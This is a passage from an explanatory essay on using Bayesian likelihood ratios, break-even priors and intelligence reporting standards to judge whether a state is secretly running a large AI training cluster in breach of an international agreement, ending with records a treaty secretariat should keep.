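A partner government then reports that the building houses a training cluster, without saying how it knows. The analysts think the partner would make this report in 60% of cases if the state were hiding a run and in 20% if it were not, a ratio of 3. If the report is independent of the first evidence, the combined ratio is 8 × 3 = 24, and the three posteriors rise to 20%, 56% and 86%.

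The partner may, however, have seen the same electricity data and drawn the same conclusion. In that case it would have made its report whether or not the state was cheating, and the report adds nothing. If s is the chance that the second report merely repeats the first evidence, the ratio it adds is

(s + (1 − s) × 0.6) / (s + (1 − s) × 0.2)

| Chance that the report is a repeat (illustrative) | Ratio it adds | Combined ratio | Prior 1% | Prior 5% | Prior 20% |
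|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 24 | 20% | 56% | 86% |
| 20% | 1.9 | 15 | 13% | 44% | 79% |
| 50% | 1.3 | 11 | 10% | 36% | 73% |
| 100% | 1 | 8 | 7% | 30% | 67% |

Even a modest suspicion of a shared source removes much of the report's value as evidence. A 20% chance of repetition lowers the ratio from 3 to 1.9, because a repeated report is certain to appear whether or not the state is compliant, so repeats soon make up most of the reports that appear when it is.

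More reports of the same kind add little evidence. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), which is about false positives in science, explains that correlated results count as a smaller number of independent ones. For n reports with a correlation of ρ between each pair, a common approximation of that number is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Ten reports with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.8 independent ones, and the total stays below 2 however many more are added.

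An AI agreement could easily produce this problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which intelligence agencies and domestic police look for chips together, using whistleblowers, power monitoring and supply-chain records. One tip could reach an analyst through all three channels. The best remedy is to ask each reporting service where its information came from. A service that will not name its source can often still say whether it relied on the electricity data. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees American intelligence agencies, has a rule that helps. Under its *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, analysts must give a numbered citation whenever a judgement or a confidence level depends on a source,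 so a reader can notice the same source behind two reports.

### Estimating the ratio before anyone has cheated

The analysts agreed on 64% and 8% without much data for either. The 64% is harder to measure because it describes what a state would do if it were trying to avoid detection. Scher and Thiergart (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024) expect that a state could divide a run among many sites of 5,000 chips. Each site would draw about 6 MW, similar to the power used by 5,500 American homes. If half of all violators did this and none of their sites looked unusual, the 64% would fall to 32% and the ratio to 4.

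The 8% rate among compliant states limits the ratio. Even if every violator produced an anomaly, the ratio would be at most 1 divided by 0.08, or 12.5. The 8% is also easier to estimate than the rate among violators, because analysts can measure how often innocent sites look suspicious before any state has broken the agreement.

Some of the data exist. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US survey in which 3% of commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A cooling tower on a small building is therefore unusual, but at that rate a country with a million small buildings would have 30,000 with cooling towers, and a monitor who searched the whole country would find many of them.

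The rate therefore has to depend on how monitors found the site. Suppose a compliant country has 500 undeclared sites with large, steady loads. If each has a 1 in 500 chance per year of looking like a hidden cluster after routine checks, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.998^500, or 63%, so the ratio could be no higher than 1.6. For the overall chance to be the 8% the analysts assumed, the chance per site would have to be about 1 in 6,000. An anomaly at a building identified by a tip would be stronger evidence than the same anomaly found by searching 500 sites.

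Lower thresholds make this worse. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would prohibit more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, so its monitors would have to consider far more compliant buildings than monitors of the notification agreement would.

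Software that recognises data centres in satellite images needs the same check. In a small test described by Koopmanschap and Barten, a classifier found every data centre above 10 MW and missed four smaller ones. This is some evidence about the 64%, but not about how many ordinary buildings the software would flag. A test set can hide how often flags would be wrong in practice if its mix of positive and negative examples differs from the real one. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (2026) describes a service that detects underwater waves in radar images. Its developers trained it on equal numbers of positive and negative examples before they knew the real proportion, then kept that balance in each later model without examining it. If a classifier finds every hidden cluster and wrongly flags 5% of other sites, about 95% of its flags would be correct in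 a balanced test, but only one in 26 would be correct in a country with one hidden cluster and 500 other sites.

A practical way to measure innocent anomalies has four steps:

1. Choose sites whose use is known, including cryptocurrency mines and smelters as well as data centres.
2. Give analysts the images and power data for each site, but hide what it is.
3. Count how many sites they would report as possible undeclared training runs.
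4. Let them make the usual checks of permits and ownership, and count how many sites still look suspicious.

Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers*, which lists 75 sites with their power capacity, images and construction timelines, could supply part of the sample. Public listings contain errors, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, and some of these would look like concealment. SynMax, which sells thermal drone surveys, gives an example from Red Oak, Texas, on its page *Beyond the Visual*. An industry database listed a 52 MW unit as under construction, with a start date of 28 February 2026, but a drone found it running on 21 January. Under the notification agreement, a unit running five weeks before its listed start date might have looked like an undeclared cluster.

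A sample of 75 is far too small to support the analysts' 8%. Even if none of the 75 looked suspicious, the 95% upper bound on the rate per site would be 3.9%. Lowering that bound to 1 in 6,000 would take about 18,000 site-years with nothing suspicious. American sites may also be a poor guide to Chinese ones, where permits and company records are harder for foreigners to check. For now, a reasonable range for the ratio in this case might be 4 to 16.

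### The break-even prior

The three analysts could argue for months about whether the right prior is 1%, 5% or 20%. A more useful question is how high the prior would have to be for the evidence to matter. The break-even prior is the prior at which the evidence brings the posterior exactly to a stated threshold:

break-even prior odds = threshold odds / likelihood ratio

For a threshold of 50%, the threshold odds are 1, so a ratio of 8 gives break-even odds of 1/8, or a prior of 11%. The minister can now ask whether more than one in nine states with this one's motives, chips and secrecy would be hiding a run. Officials can answer that without an exact rate. One might say yes, because the Washington–Moscow record of about 10% is only just below 11%, and weaker monitoring makes cheating more tempting here. A colleague could dispute the effect of monitoring, and both would know what could change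 their minds.

The threshold for acting should depend on what the government plans to do. If F is the harm from acting against a compliant state and M is the harm from failing to act against a violator, acting makes sense when the probability of a violation exceeds F / (F + M). Asking for access to a site does little harm if the state is innocent. If missing a violation would be four times worse, the threshold is 20%. A false public accusation might end the agreement. If that would be nine times worse than missing a violation, the threshold is 90%.

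| Threshold (illustrative) | Break-even prior, ratio 8 | Ratio 11 | Ratio 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, ask for access | 3.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| 50%, violation as likely as not | 11% | 8.6% | 4.0% |
| 90%, accuse publicly | 53% | 46% | 27% |

With the first evidence alone, the analysts with priors of 5% and 20% both support a request for access, and all three analysts oppose an accusation. The first two disagree about whether a violation is more likely than not, but this affects neither decision. The analyst with a prior of 1% would oppose the request as well. If the partner's report proved fully independent, that analyst's posterior would rise to 19.5%, just short of the threshold for a request.

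The break-even prior is only as accurate as the estimate of the likelihood ratio. If the ratio could be anywhere from 4 to 16, the break-even prior for even odds runs from 20% down to 6%. People with priors outside that range can tell whether the evidence puts them above or below even odds, but anyone inside it needs a better estimate of the ratio. The method is also open to political manipulation, because someone who knows that the break-even prior is 11% can claim to believe 12%. Officials should therefore record their priors before anyone calculates the break-even prior.

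### Writing the report

US intelligence analysts work under Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). Later amendments leave its rules on uncertainty in place. The directive defines "very unlikely" as a probability of 5% to 20%, "unlikely" as 20% to 45%, "roughly even chance" as 45% to 55%, "likely" as 55% to 80% and "very likely" as 80% to 95%. On the first evidence, one of the three analysts would therefore tell their minister that a violation is very unlikely, another that it is unlikely and the third that it is likely, although they agree completely about the building.

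None of these terms covers the whole range from 7% to 67%, so the report should give the numbers. Marchio recalls in *If the Weatherman Can* that the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency was already wondering in the 1970s why his analysts could not give percentages as weather forecasters did.

Directive 203 requires analysts to separate evidence from assumptions, to state any assumption that an argument depends on, and to explain what follows if that assumption is wrong. The prior in this case is such an assumption, so a report that gives only the posterior does not meet the standard, even though the directive does not mention priors or likelihood ratios.

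The directive also distinguishes the probability of an event from confidence, which refers to the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement. A report must not state a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a probability. A paper from the National Intelligence University describes how sentences that combined the two confused senior officials. "We have low confidence that a violation is unlikely" could easily sound like a warning that a violation is likely, when it may only mean that the evidence is poor.

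A report on this case should contain:

- the event and period it covers, here a run above the threshold that the state is hiding now
- each prior, with the date on which the analyst recorded it
- the reference classes used and rejected, with reasons
- the likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence, and any source that two pieces may share
- the posterior for each prior
- the confidence level and the reasons for it, in a separate sentence
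- the main innocent explanations, and the information that would change the judgement

The summary for the minister can still be short. This one assumes an even chance that the partner's report is a repeat:

The evidence does not settle whether the state is hiding a training run. The probability that it is hiding one is 10%, 36% or 73%, depending on whether 1%, 5% or 20% of states in its position would do so. The 1% comes from the record of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the 5% and 20% come from adjusting the Washington–Moscow record for AI. We rejected chip smuggling as a guide because it mostly reflects the behaviour of traders. Together, the images, power data and partner report are about 11 times more probable if the state is hiding a run than if it is not, though this figure could be anywhere from 8 to 24 depending on the partner's source. Our confidence is low because nobody has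 measured how often ordinary sites look like this. The building may be a cryptocurrency mine, and a visit would probably settle the matter.

The summary's range of 8 to 24 understates the uncertainty because it covers only the doubt about the partner's source. If the first ratio also varies from 4 to 16, the combined range becomes 4 to 48. The full report should show that calculation too.

*Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026) supports this format, although it concerns a different kind of violation, forbidden AI use in academic writing. It recommends stating the prior, the evidence used, the evidence missing and the posterior. It also treats "insufficient evidence" as a proper answer, because most guesses of guilt are wrong when violations are rare. Directive 203, by contrast, tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong. The directive's advice is better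 for a minister who must decide this week. A report can say that the evidence is insufficient for an accusation and still give the probabilities that justify asking for a visit.

### Four mistakes and how to spot them

| Mistake | Sign in the report | Effect on the analyst who started at 5% (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the prior after seeing the evidence | No dated prior, or one that rose when the images arrived | Moving to 20% turns 30% into 67% |
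| Counting the same history in the prior and the evidence | One past incident supports both numbers | Doubling the ratio to 16 turns 30% into 46% |
| Using a rival's reputation as a rate | No list of cases and no denominator | Entering "they usually cheat" as 80% turns 30% into 97% |
| Reading "no precedent" as zero | A prior of zero, or a clean record offered as reassurance | The posterior is 0%, whatever the evidence |

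A late change to the prior is hard to notice because it feels like good judgement. An analyst who moves from 5% to 20% because the building looks sinister in the images has in effect given them a likelihood ratio of 38 instead of 8. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, likewise requires prior probabilities to be assigned before anyone examines the essay. An analyst sometimes has a good reason to revise a prior later, such as discovering an error in the treaty data. The report should then show both versions and explain the change.

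Double counting misled analysts about Iraq. They let the country's past deception shape both their starting assumption and their reading of new evidence. Past conduct can still affect the likelihood ratio if it changes what the evidence means. For example, if a state is known to disguise clusters as cryptocurrency mines, a building that looks like a mine is less reassuring. The analyst then has to explain why this effect is separate from the one already in the prior.

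A rival's record is legitimate evidence when the analyst counts cases and years. Its reputation doesn't show how often it broke agreements relative to its opportunities to do so, and usually reflects accusations by the analyst's own government. Analysts can test their method by replacing the rival's name with their own state's. If the method then seems unfair, it was probably measuring hostility toward the rival.

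Setting the prior to zero because there is no precedent is the only one of these mistakes that evidence can never correct. Zero odds multiplied by 8, or by any larger number, are still zero. An analyst who would change their mind if inspectors found the cluster does not hold a prior of zero, and should write down a small positive number instead.

### Records that a new agreement should keep

A real violation rate for AI agreements will take decades to establish, but the joint secretariat can make it possible to calculate one by keeping the right records from the first day. The formula for converting the rate of findings into a violation rate also requires the detection probability and the false-finding probability. Under older treaties, analysts had to guess these two probabilities.

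| Record | What it lets analysts estimate |
|---|---|
| Parties, capable parties and sites monitored each year | The denominators |
| Every anomaly, how monitors found it and how it was explained | How often innocent sites look suspicious |
| Searches that found nothing, and sites or periods nobody could check | How much a clean record is worth |
| Results of trials in which a team hides a test cluster | Detection probability |
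| Each breach by type, with separate dates for its start, discovery and formal finding | Rates of new and continuing violations, and delays |
| Findings that monitors later withdrew, and those still in dispute | False-finding probability |
| Priors and likelihood ratios, sealed when analysts make them | How accurate past judgements were |

The log of anomalies would become useful long before the count of violations. Five years of a two-party agreement give only ten party-years, but if monitors follow 500 sites in each country, they have 5,000 site-years. Ten anomalies that turned out to be innocent would give a rate of 0.2% per site-year, with a 95% interval from about 0.1% to 0.4%. Monitors should record an anomaly as innocent only when they have established what the site was doing. If they record unexplained cases as innocent because no violation came to light, any hidden violations among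 them will make later anomalies look harmless.

Governments will have reasons to resist such a log, because a list of every suspicious-looking site could expose military facilities, and a detailed account of why monitors dismissed each one would show a violator how to disguise a site as a cryptocurrency mine. Baker and colleagues expect satellite images to work best in combination with inspections of suspect sites, and inspections would add more sensitive detail to the log. The secretariat could keep the full log under joint control and give each government only yearly counts by type of site, method of detection and outcome. Those counts would be enough to replace the 8% in this case with a measured rate.
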